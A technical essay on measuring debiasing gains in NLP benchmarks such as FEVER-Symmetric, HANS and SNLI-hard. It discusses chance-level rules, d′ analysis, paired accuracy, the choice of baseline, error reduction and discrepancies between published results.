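The absolute score is more informative than the gain. Since a cannot exceed 1, r cannot exceed 2 × (1 − accuracy). At 95% accuracy, at most 10% of the answers come from the claim alone. At 66%, the share could be anything from zero to 68%. The formula is a simplification, because a real model probably combines the cue with the evidence in many of its answers, but a more realistic formula would have more unknowns and be no easier to identify from one score.

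### Chance levels and rules that invert the cue

A cue-based rule's score depends on which pairs the test set includes. On all four crossed FEVER pairs, any rule that uses only the claim scores exactly 50%, whether it follows the cue or inverts it. On the three generated pairs, which Schuster and colleagues used for their results, a claim-only rule gets one of the two pairs with the handwritten claim right. The third pair has the original claim with its label reversed, so a rule that gives that claim its original FEVER label scores 1/3 overall, and a rule that gives it the opposite label scores 2/3.

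On a three-label hard subset, the bias-only model scores 0% by definition. A rule that avoids the bias-only model's answer and guesses between the other two labels scores 50% without using the premise.

| Rule | Four FEVER pairs | Three generated pairs | Three-label hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Avoid the answer the cue suggests | 50% | 67% | 50% |

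The scores of 33% and 67% for the generated pairs hold only if the cue reveals the label of every original claim. If a claim-only model predicts that label correctly for a share q of the original claims, it scores (2 − q)/3 by following its prediction and (1 + q)/3 by inverting it. With q = 0.8, these scores are 40% and 60%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' best FEVER-Symmetric score, 66.3%, is almost exactly what a model would get on the generated pairs by perfectly inverting the cue. Their model cannot be inverting the cue everywhere, because that would sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary FEVER data, where it kept 86.5%. It could still invert the cue when the evidence leaves it undecided, which would reduce accuracy on ordinary data much less. A model can also gain accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by inverting the cue.

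Later researchers do not always make clear which version of the FEVER set they used. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe a set in which each claim occurs with each label, which fits the version with the four pairs. But they list their own results next to the 61.6% that Schuster and colleagues obtained with weighting, which was measured on the generated pairs.

The scores of ordinary models suggest that the later results also come from the generated pairs alone. BERT got 58.3% of the generated pairs right in the original paper. If it also got about 86% of the original pairs right, as it did on the FEVER development data, its score on all four pairs (one original and three generated) would be about 65%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 56.5% for ordinary BERT, and Sanh and colleagues report 55.1%, both closer to 58.3% than to 65%.

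The small TinyBERT model of Sanh and colleagues scored 43.1%, which no claim-only rule could produce on the four pairs. Its accuracy on the FEVER development data was 69.4%, and the formula for following the cue gives 43.5% when q = 0.694. The close match may be partly luck, but it is what we would expect if TinyBERT answers mostly from the claim and the test contained only generated pairs. Only the evaluation code and data could show which pairs the test contained. Using only the generated pairs instead of all four could change the same model's score by about seven points, which is as much as many debiasing methods gain.

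A model can produce a typical gain on a hard subset by avoiding the cue's answer on a small share of items. With BERT on the SNLI hard subset, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy for ordinary training, 82.2% for the product of experts and 83.0% for the focal loss. Suppose that on some items the ordinary model guesses among all three labels, while the debiased model guesses only between the two that the cue does not suggest. Accuracy on those items rises from 33% to 50%. This would account for the product of experts' gain if it happened on 10% of the subset, and for the focal loss's gain if it happened on 15%.

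### Answering "entailment" less often on HANS

A model that answers "entailment" less often will lose accuracy on the entailed half of HANS and gain accuracy on the non-entailed half. Sanh and colleagues' ordinary BERT got 98.12% of the entailed pairs and 26.74% of the non-entailed pairs right, while Clark and colleagues' product of experts got 64.67% and 71.16%. The debiased model has the higher average, but it gets more than a third of the entailed pairs wrong.

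Signal detection theory can separate a change in the threshold for answering "entailment" from a change in how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair. Suppose the model computes an entailment score for each pair and answers "entailment" when the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of entailed pairs and those of non-entailed pairs each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity:

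d′ = z(accuracy on entailed pairs) + z(accuracy on non-entailed pairs)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution below which a share p of the distribution lies, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but not d′.

With the figures above, d′ falls from about 1.46 to 0.93. The two models come from different papers, but the comparison comes out the same way within Clark and colleagues' paper, which also reports their own baseline for each HANS rule. The table's accuracies on the two halves are theirs, and the means and d′ values are calculated from those accuracies.

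| HANS rule | Ordinary BERT, entailed / non-entailed | Product of experts, entailed / non-entailed | Mean accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96.3 / 49.0 | 53.7 / 81.3 | 72.7 → 67.5 | 1.76 → 0.98 |
| Subsequence | 99.6 / 7.9 | 69.5 / 62.9 | 53.7 → 66.2 | 1.22 → 0.84 |
| Constituent | 99.3 / 22.3 | 70.9 / 69.2 | 60.8 → 70.1 | 1.70 → 1.05 |
| All pairs | 98.4 / 26.4 | 64.7 / 71.2 | 62.4 → 67.9 | 1.51 → 0.93 |

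Sensitivity falls for all three rules, and for lexical overlap mean accuracy also falls, by five points. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary model with a d′ of 1.46 would score about 77% on HANS if its threshold lay midway between the two means. The best debiased BERT model in these papers scores lower, at 72%, although finding that threshold would require labelled sentences like those in HANS.

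Learned-Mixin does not have this effect. The same calculation gives it a d′ of 1.55, slightly above the ordinary model's 1.51, although it had the smallest gain in mean accuracy of the four methods. If debiasing is meant to help a model tell entailed from non-entailed pairs, mean accuracy may rank these methods in the wrong order.

The d′ values depend on assumptions about the distributions of scores. The two groups of scores may differ in spread, and when accuracy is close to 100%, z depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. The accuracies are also averages over eight runs. If the threshold differs from run to run, averaging the accuracies before computing d′ makes d′ look too low. This probably affects the debiased model more, since in the experiments of Sanh and colleagues, accuracy on entailed pairs had a standard deviation of 8.1 points with the product of experts and 0.6 with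 ordinary training.

The scores that each run gave to each pair would resolve most of this ambiguity. From them, one could compute how often a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. This is the area under the ROC curve, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming normal distributions. The scores would also show how much the results depend on how researchers merge the three MNLI labels into two. For example, if a model gives entailment a probability of 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each, choosing the most probable label gives entailment, but adding the other two probabilities first gives non-entailment, at 0.6.

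A shift in the threshold could reflect less reliance on word overlap. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so if a model stops treating overlap as a sign of entailment, its entailment scores should fall on all of them. A model that has become less likely to answer "entailment" for any input would show the same pattern on HANS. The small drop on MNLI is some evidence against a large general shift, but scores on entailed pairs with few shared words would test this more directly. The HANS gain may well reflect weaker reliance on overlap, but it is poor evidence that the model uses sentence structure better.

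### Paired accuracy and the gap between aligned and opposed items

Evaluations can identify more if they keep related items together. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that should flip the label. According to the survey, a model that relies only on a spurious correlation cannot be right on both the original and the changed version.

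Such a test can use the four FEVER pairs and needs no new data. For each claim, the model counts as correct only if it gives the right answer with both pieces of evidence. Any rule that uses only the claim then scores 0%, including one that inverts the cue or always gives the same label. Random guessing scores 25%.

Ordinary accuracy does not determine paired accuracy, the share of claims for which a model gets both items right. A model that gets 58% of the items right could have a paired accuracy anywhere from 16% to 58%. At 66% ordinary accuracy, the range is 32% to 66%. Paired accuracy could therefore rise sharply or fall when ordinary accuracy rises from 58% to 66%.

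Another measure is the gap in accuracy between cue-aligned items, where following the cue gives the right label, and cue-opposed items, where it gives the wrong one. In the mixture formula, accuracy is r + (1 − r)a on aligned items and (1 − r)a on opposed items, so the gap is r. The next table applies both measures to the invented cases above. Its paired accuracies hold if the model uses the cue for either both items with a given claim or neither, and if its other answers are right or wrong independently of each other.

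| | Fewer cue-based answers (r from 0.8 to 0.6) | Better answers (a from 0.66 to 0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 58% → 66% | 58% → 66% |
| Accuracy on aligned items | 98% → 96% | 83% → 91% |
| Accuracy on opposed items | 18% → 36% | 33% → 41% |
| Gap | 80 → 60 points | 50 → 50 points |
| Paired accuracy | 16% → 32% | 22% → 34% |

Paired accuracy rises in both cases, so it cannot show whether the model relies less on the cue. The gap can, but following and inverting the cue cancel out in it. A model that follows the cue on 40% of the claims, inverts it on another 40% and answers the rest with 90% accuracy has a gap of zero. Its paired accuracy is only 16%, the same as for a model that follows the cue on 80% of the claims. A small gap together with high paired accuracy is therefore much better evidence that a model relies little on the cue than either alone.

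The gap is also hard to interpret where alignment and label coincide. On HANS, all aligned pairs are labelled entailment and all opposed pairs non-entailment, so a general reluctance to answer "entailment" also narrows the gap. With Clark and colleagues' product of experts, the gap fell from 72 points to −6.5. The four FEVER pairs avoid this problem because both labels occur with aligned and with opposed items. Averaging the separate gaps for SUPPORTS and REFUTES removes the effect of a general preference for one label if the model ignores the cue.

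Published results sometimes allow a rough estimate of the gap in accuracy between easy and hard items. For SNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report BERT's accuracy on the full test set and on the hard subset. If a third of the test set is hard, accuracy on the easy items is about 95.5% with ordinary training, 94.0% with the product of experts and 92.8% with the focal loss. The gap then shrinks from 15 points with ordinary training to about 12 with the product of experts and 10 with the focal loss.

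About half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the easy items. In the mixture formula with a = 0.9, less reliance on the cue would raise accuracy on opposed items by nine times as much as it lowers accuracy on aligned ones, but in these results the two changes are roughly equal. The debiased models seem to have stopped using the cue mostly on items where they had little other useful information, or to have started avoiding the cue's answer on those items. Mislabelled items in the hard subset may also have limited the rise in accuracy there, and differences of one or two points are uncertain.

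### When a feature counts as spurious

All these measures require someone to decide which features count as cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for a strict criterion under which no single feature in a language understanding task should carry information about the label by itself. With two labels, the probability of each label given any one word should be exactly one half. The paper calls tasks that meet this condition competency problems. On this view, even the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious, because the word can also occur in negated or sarcastic sentences, and a competent reader would not judge by the word alone.

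Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. Suppose annotators draw examples from an unbiased source, but when a negative example contains a certain word, they discard it with probability k and draw again. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − k). If the annotators discard half of the negative examples with the word, the share is 67% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. For example, a share of 55% is one standard error away from an even split in 100 examples and ten standard errors away in 10,000.

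When the researchers applied a significance test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, they found many more correlations than earlier work had listed. Very common words such as "for" and "to" are correlated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near" with entailment. To check whether models learn such weak correlations, the researchers gave single-word inputs to a trained ALBERT model, a relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with it and the 50 most weakly correlated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly correlated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. Such inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences could be different.

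Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that whether a feature correlates with the label is a separate question from whether it affects the label. He uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, with sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". If most reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" does not change whether a sentence is positive. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to the word. He thinks researchers should mainly look for correlations of this kind, because they can easily reverse in a new setting, such as one where reviewers prefer sushi.

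Conversely, a perfectly balanced feature can matter a great deal to the task. Suppose half of the positive and half of the negative reviews use a negated verb such as "wasn't", with the adjective chosen to match the label. Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses the sentence's meaning.

A model relies on a cue to the extent that its answer changes when the cue changes and everything relevant to the task stays fixed. A symmetric set controls how well the cue predicts the label across the test items. This balancing removes the accuracy advantage of following the cue, but it does not test how the model responds when the cue changes within an otherwise identical input, so a gain on the set does not directly measure a change in reliance.

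For many cues in these datasets, it is also unclear how a model should respond to such a change. Removing "did not" from a claim usually reverses its meaning, so a good model should change its answer too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are common in language tasks. The label depends on them, so a model should not be invariant to them, and there is no reason to expect them to be uninformative. A model that ignored "did not" would therefore make mistakes, as would one that always treated it as a sign of REFUTES.

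Eisenstein concludes that one cannot usefully define a spurious feature without knowing the task. In his toy example, neither criterion separates negation from the adjective, although researchers worry far more about models that predict contradiction from "not" than from the adjective. They need another reason to treat negation differently, for example that a function word should not be informative across many tasks.

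### Whether balancing removes every cue

FEVER-Symmetric balances every word in the claims and every word in the evidence, but not combinations of the two. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses a small example to show that such imbalances are difficult to remove. In a training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model can learn what the words mean, but it can also memorise the four word pairs. If it memorised the pairs, it would call "not very good" positive because of "very good", and it would have no basis for judging "good" alone.

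Balancing the word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn in the example, because each pair would then occur equally often with both labels. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the dataset's longest text makes the labels unpredictable. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all spurious correlations and keeps the task intact. They accept that balancing can remove some of these correlations and improve generalisation.

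The same problem affects hard subsets. A stronger bias-only model detects subtler cues, so filtering out the items it gets right removes more of those cues. But it also solves more items by legitimate means, and filtering removes those too. If the filter model were as good as possible, the remaining items would contain no signal it could use.

Another way to balance data is to make small edits to existing examples, as people do when they build contrast sets by slightly altering test items and labeling the results. Gardner and colleagues prove that, under strong independence assumptions, such edits remove single-word correlations from biased data only if the label changes half of the time. The one exception is flipping every feature in every example, which is not practical for text. The researchers do not expect real edits to meet the independence assumptions.

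They compared this result with two existing contrast sets. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the median per-word rate at which edits changed the label was 43%, and almost no words in the edited questions predicted the answer better than chance. In IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many predictive words as the originals. The generated FEVER pairs have the same problem as the IMDb reviews, since the label always changes where they reuse an original claim.

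Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether complete balance is desirable. People often fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on fully balanced data could not learn these defaults. This argument concerns training data more than test sets, but it also affects how test scores should be interpreted. The handwritten evidence in FEVER-Symmetric often contradicts real-world facts. A debiasing method could therefore raise accuracy by making a model rely less on its world knowledge, even if the model still treated "did not" as a sign of REFUTES.

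## How the choice of baseline changes the size of a gain

A gain can be large because the debiased model does well or because the ordinary model does badly. Ordinary training also varies, and results on FEVER-Symmetric show how much this can affect the size of a gain.

### Three baselines for the same test set

Three groups each trained an ordinary BERT on FEVER for three epochs. Its accuracy on the symmetric set was 58.3% for Schuster and colleagues, 56.49% for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 55.13% for Sanh and colleagues. The last figure is an average over six runs with a standard deviation of 1.5, so some of the spread is probably chance. Still, the highest and lowest baselines differ by 3.2 points, almost as much as the 3.3 points that Schuster and colleagues gained with their weighting method.

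The table shows the gain of each debiased model against each of the three baselines.

| Debiased model | Score | Gain over 58.3 (Schuster) | Gain over 56.49 (Karimi Mahabadi) | Gain over 55.13 (Sanh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, Schuster and colleagues | 61.6 | +3.3 (own baseline) | +5.1 | +6.5 |
| Focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 64.02 | +5.7 | +7.5 (own baseline) | +8.9 |
| Product of experts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 66.25 | +8.0 | +9.8 (own baseline) | +11.1 |
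| Product of experts, Sanh and colleagues | 59.95 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +4.8 (own baseline) |
| The same, plus ordinary loss | 57.86 | −0.4 | +1.4 | +2.7 (own baseline) |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues copied the 61.6% from the earlier paper and subtracted their own baseline from it. This favored the older weighting method, which has a gain of 5.1 points in their results table. They did the same with the HANS results of Clark and colleagues, whose weighting method gained 6.8 points in the original paper and 7.3 in theirs.

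Changing the baseline shifts every gain in a column by the same amount, so the product of experts stays 4.7 points ahead of the weighting method in all three columns. But the two models come from different training setups. Ordinary BERT scored 1.8 points higher in Schuster and colleagues' setup, and the product of experts might have scored higher there too. The published scores don't show how its lead would change. If it also gained 1.8 points, it would lead by 6.5 points, but if the better setup mainly helps weak models, the lead could be smaller than 4.7.

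The version of the test set matters even more. Utama and colleagues tested the same ordinary BERT on both versions in the public repository, and it scored 57.9% on version 1 and 64.4% on version 2. Neither Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues nor Sanh and colleagues state which version they used, but their baselines of 56.49% and 55.13% fit version 1. Comparing a baseline from version 1 with a debiased score from version 2 would show a gain of 6.5 points for a method that does nothing. This mistake would be easy to miss, because Utama and colleagues' product of experts scored 65.5% on version 2, which looks like a close replication of the 66.25% above, but 61.7% on version 1.

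### Errors in copied results

Figures copied from earlier papers can also be wrong. In their FEVER results, Sanh and colleagues credit Schuster and colleagues with 57.46% on the symmetric set and call the method a product of experts. Schuster and colleagues actually weighted the training claims, and they reported 61.6%. The source of the 57.46% is unclear. The error changes the ranking, because Sanh and colleagues' own product of experts scored 59.95%, which is 2.5 points above the copied figure but 1.7 points below the original.

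The same results give 84.46% for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts on the FEVER development data, but the original paper reports 86.46%. This looks like a typing error, but it reverses a comparison. Sanh and colleagues reached 85.29% when they added the ordinary loss, which is better than 84.46% but worse than 86.46%.

The HANS results contain a similar discrepancy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that their product of experts reaches accuracies of 36.08%, 59.18% and 14.63% on the non-entailed pairs of the three HANS rules, an average of 36.63%, but Sanh and colleagues list 33.30% for the same method. Sanh and colleagues also combine results from two models in one row. The HANS figures come from a model debiased against word overlap and related cues, and the MNLI hard score comes from a model debiased against cues in the hypothesis. This makes Sanh and colleagues' own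 method look worse than it should, since they used the same kind of weak learner for both tests.

Comparing scores from different papers can mislead when their baselines differ, even if the figures are copied correctly. On the matched MNLI hard test set, Sanh and colleagues reached 77.63% with the product of experts plus ordinary loss. They note that this surpasses the 76.81% that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reported for a product of experts with a hypothesis-only model. But Sanh and colleagues' ordinary BERT already scored 76.96%, compared with 75.88% for the ordinary BERT in the other paper. The newer method therefore gained 0.7 points over its own baseline, while the older one gained 0.9.

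None of these errors affects the gains that Sanh and colleagues computed from their own runs.

### What makes a baseline weak

A baseline is weak if ordinary training could easily have produced a better score. This can happen for several reasons:

- The base model is small or old.
- The researchers tried several settings for the debiased model but only one for the ordinary model.
- Training stopped before the ordinary model had learned what it could from the data.
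- The ordinary model had less training data, or less suitable data, than was available.
- The figure comes from another paper, with a different training setup or test set.

Unequal tuning is easy to overlook when the ordinary model has no setting that corresponds to the one being tuned. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on twelve other datasets. For each dataset, they used its development data to choose the strength of debiasing from seven values. The ordinary model had no such setting, so it did not benefit from the development data. The debiased BERT models scored higher on the ten datasets outside MNLI, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. For a stricter comparison, they could have trained seven ordinary models, for example with different learning rates, and used the development data to choose the best one for each dataset.

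The effect of training data is clearest on PAWS, the Quora challenge set, where ordinary BERT got less than 10% of the non-duplicates right. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, overall accuracy on the remaining pairs was 71.63% for ordinary BERT and 77.05% with confidence regularisation. The gain was 5.4 points because both models were trained on the extra pairs. If only the debiased model had been, the gain would have included the effect of the extra data.

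More data does not always make a stronger baseline. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained RoBERTa-large on the MNLI examples for which the model's confidence in the correct label had stayed low. With about 25% of the training data, it did well on both MNLI and HANS. After a further 13%, made up of more biased examples, it no longer did well on HANS. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

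### SNLI-hard with two base models

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied the same methods to BERT and to InferSent, an older sentence encoder, so their results show how much a gain depends on the base model. The last column gives the share of the ordinary model's errors on the hard subset that debiasing removed.

| Base model and training | Full SNLI test set | Hard subset | Gain on hard subset | Error reduction |
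|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, ordinary | 84.24 | 68.91 | | |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.35 | 73.69 | +4.8 | 15% |
| InferSent, focal loss | 73.54 | 73.05 | +4.1 | 13% |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.53 | 80.53 | | |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.11 | 82.15 | +1.6 | 8% |
| BERT, focal loss | 89.57 | 83.01 | +2.5 | 13% |

The product of experts gained three times as many points on InferSent as on BERT, but the best debiased InferSent model is 6.8 points below an ordinary BERT. Replacing InferSent with BERT adds 11.6 points on the hard subset without any debiasing, more than twice the largest gain in the table. Combining the two changes gives less than the sum of their gains. Adding the 4.8 points gained on InferSent to an ordinary BERT's score would give 85.3%, but the product of experts on BERT reached 82.15%.

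Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reasonably included InferSent to compare their methods with earlier ones that used it. Their summary of the results is less helpful because it lists gains from different models together. The gains of 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric and 7.4 on HANS come from BERT, while the gain of 4.8 on the SNLI hard subset comes from InferSent. The largest gain with BERT on that subset was 2.5 points.

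The focal loss lowers InferSent's accuracy on the full test set by 10.7 points, and the drop comes from the easy items. Of 1,000 test items, roughly 333 are hard and 667 easy. With the focal loss, the model gets about 14 more hard items right and about 121 fewer easy ones. Its accuracy on easy items falls from about 92% to 74%, almost the same as on hard items. Because the gap between easy and hard items closed mostly through new errors on easy items, the small gap alone doesn't show that the model is nearly free of the cue.

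With BERT, the same loss function lowered the score on the full test set by only one point. A plausible reason for the difference is that the focal loss gives little weight to the examples that the bias-only model gets right. BERT learned a lot about language in pretraining and can solve many of those examples anyway, while InferSent has to learn more of the task from them.

In reading comprehension, a base model can also be at a disadvantage because it is older. Clark and colleagues' largest gain on Adversarial SQuAD, from an F1 score of 42.5 to 51.8, was for BiDAF, a reading model that predates BERT. An ordinary BERT trained by Sanh and colleagues scored 54.0 on the same version of the test, AddSent. Their product of experts raised BERT's score to 54.9, and adding the ordinary loss raised it to 56.8.

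BiDAF starts low on AddSent partly because the test's misleading sentences were found using BiDAF models. On AddOneSent, which was made without using any model, ordinary BiDAF scored 53.9 and ordinary BERT 58.8. BERT's lead was 4.9 points there, compared with 11.4 on AddSent.

### Percentage points and error reduction

A five-point gain is probably harder to achieve from a baseline of 81% than from 69%, because the stronger model has fewer errors left to correct. BERT already solves many of the items that InferSent gets wrong, presumably the easier ones, so debiasing has to correct more difficult items to gain the same number of points.

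Error reduction partly corrects for this by dividing the gain by the errors that the ordinary model made:

error reduction = (debiased accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / (100 − ordinary accuracy)

On the SNLI hard subset, the focal loss gained 4.1 points with InferSent and 2.5 with BERT. InferSent's baseline error rate was 31.1% and BERT's was 19.5%, so the method removed about 13% of the errors in both cases.

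Another advantage of error reduction is that it is the same with or without a correction for guessing. Suppose a model solves some items and guesses at random on the rest. Guessing raises accuracy above the share of solved items, but it scales the errors before and after debiasing by the same factor, which cancels out in the formula.

Measuring gains as a share of errors removed, rather than in percentage points, can change which gain looks larger. On the hard subset of the mismatched MNLI development set, debiasing with a product of experts raised InferSent's accuracy from 56.53% to 59.14% and BERT's from 77.55% to 79.23%. InferSent gained more points (2.6 compared with 1.7), but debiasing removed a larger share of BERT's errors (7.5% compared with 6.0%).

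Wrong labels are one limit of this measure. Suppose 10% of the items in the SNLI hard subset had wrong labels and no sensible model could get them right. An ordinary BERT would then have only 9.5% correctable errors instead of 19.5%, and the product of experts would have removed 17% of them, not 8%. For InferSent, the figure would rise from 15% to 23%. InferSent's figure would then be about a third higher than BERT's, instead of nearly double. Nobody knows the share of wrong labels in the subset, and the correction matters more for better baselines.

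Error reduction still depends on the baseline. On FEVER-Symmetric, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts removed 22% of the errors made by their own ordinary BERT, but only 19% of those made by Schuster and colleagues' baseline. Error reduction on a hard subset also leaves out changes on the full test set. The focal loss on InferSent removed 13% of the errors on the hard subset but increased the errors on the full SNLI test set by 68%. There is also no general reason why removing a tenth of the errors should be equally difficult at every level of accuracy. Accuracies on both the hard subset and the full test set are more informative than either kind of gain.

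### Model size, pretraining and training time on HANS

Bhargava and colleagues trained ordinary models of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used both the standard training program from the Hugging Face Transformers library and their own. The table gives averages, mostly over 3 to 5 runs. With their own program, they trained BERT-base 16 times and RoBERTa-base 10 times.

| Base model | Parameters | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
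|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |

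Model size has little effect on HANS accuracy among the small BERT models. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 13 to 15 points, while HANS accuracy stays within two points of chance. With the standard program, the large improvement comes between BERT-base and BERT-large.

Pretraining also affects HANS scores. RoBERTa-base is only slightly larger than BERT-base but scores 19 points higher on HANS with the standard program and about 9 points higher with the other. ALBERT-base has fewer parameters than BERT-medium, because its layers share them, but still scores far above chance. With either program, RoBERTa-base without debiasing scores above 72%, the highest score for a debiased BERT-base in the classic papers.

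The two BERT-base results matter most for debiasing research. The model's accuracy on HANS was 54% when trained with one program and 69% with the other, although the architecture, pretrained weights and training data were the same. Several debiasing methods had reached about 69% from baselines of 61% or 62%. Bhargava and colleagues' own program trained for four epochs, and they conclude that good results on HANS require longer training. Other differences between the programs, such as batch size, may also have contributed. Accuracy varied a lot across the 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

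The two programs' MNLI scores differ by only 0.3 points, so a researcher who checks the baseline on MNLI alone could believe that training was complete when much of the possible improvement on HANS was still missing.

Longer training and debiasing may improve HANS accuracy in similar ways. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work that found longer training helps because MNLI contains a few examples that resemble the non-entailed half of HANS. Models take longer to learn these examples, and the extra training does not help without them. A product of experts gives more influence to examples where the cue misleads, which should include many of these. If so, some of its gain could come from learning within three epochs what ordinary training would learn later. Training ordinary and debiased models for longer and comparing them after every epoch would test this.

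According to Bhargava and colleagues, published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. A paper whose method reaches 66% could therefore report a gain of 3.5 to 16 points, depending on the baseline. Papers still use low baselines, such as the 52.4% in *UNMASK* (2026).

The results of Bhargava and colleagues are from 2021 and only cover models with up to 355 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger language models. Debiasing may also still help stronger models, since it can be applied to RoBERTa too. But researchers who find a gain on BERT-base should not assume they would get the same gain on a better base model.

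### Running every method in one codebase

The most direct remedy is to train all methods, including the ordinary baseline, with the same base model, data and code. Utama and colleagues did this for FEVER and ran each method five times.

| Method | FEVER development set | Symmetric set, version 1 | Gain | Symmetric set, version 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 85.8 | 57.9 | | 64.4 | |
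| Learned-Mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | +2.5 | 64.9 | +0.5 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | +3.8 | 65.5 | +1.1 |
| Weighting of claims | 85.5 | 61.7 | +3.8 | 66.5 | +2.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | +2.6 | 66.2 | +1.8 |

The weighting method gained 3.8 points on version 1, close to the 3.3 that Schuster and colleagues reported. The product of experts also gained 3.8, far less than the 9.8 that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported. Its 4.7-point lead over the weighting method disappeared on version 1, and it was a point behind on version 2.

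The original 9.8-point gain could still be correct, because the two papers used different versions of the product of experts. Utama and colleagues trained the bias-only model beforehand, on a simple summary of the word vectors in the claim, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not. Utama and colleagues' product of experts was also 3.2 points worse on the FEVER development data, so the original version may have been better. But the weighting method now looks as good as its supposed successor, and it loses less accuracy on ordinary FEVER data.

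All four gains are smaller on version 2. The higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The product of experts removed 9% of the ordinary model's errors on version 1 and only 3% on version 2. The new items must differ in some way that makes these methods less useful.

Re-running earlier methods in a shared codebase can also expose mistakes that copying their published results would hide. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues re-ran two earlier debiasing methods on InferSent, they corrected one bug in how the encoder combined word vectors and another in how the code added up the loss. They also found that the older code had skipped some test examples. They judged that the earlier paper's results were not comparable with their own.

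But researchers who re-run other people's methods may put less effort into them than into their own, which they know best and want to win. Utama and colleagues, for instance, used a default value for the entropy penalty in Learned-Mixin because they had no development data for tuning it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues adapted RUBi, a method designed for answering questions about images, and it gained only 1.1 points on FEVER-Symmetric and 0.1 on the SNLI hard subset with BERT. RUBi may be a poor method for text, or it may have needed different settings.

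Bhargava and colleagues got an even worse result with HEX, a debiasing method that tries to remove superficial features from a model's internal representation. In a single run, BERT-base with HEX reached 56% on MNLI, its training task, and 51% on HANS. The 27-point drop on MNLI shows that the model had not learned the task, so this result cannot show how well HEX works when set up properly.

The best argument for copying baseline results from the original papers is that it keeps the comparison fair. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give this reason for copying most of their comparison figures in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*. They propose a debiasing method for images and measure worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, water birds appear mostly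 against water and land birds mostly against land, so the worst group is usually birds on the "wrong" background.

Zhao and colleagues' own results give their reasoning some support. XRM, one of the rival methods, infers which group each training example belongs to. Its original paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. When Zhao and colleagues used only XRM's group labels in their own code, they reached 86.3% and 84.6%. They tested one component and did not re-run XRM in full, but the result suggests that copying the published figures was the more generous choice.

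Treating every method in the same way can also take a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with 15 others on four datasets, and average their own results over three runs. Doing the same for the other 15 would take 180 training runs, or 900 if each method were tried with five settings. Some of these methods may not have usable code.

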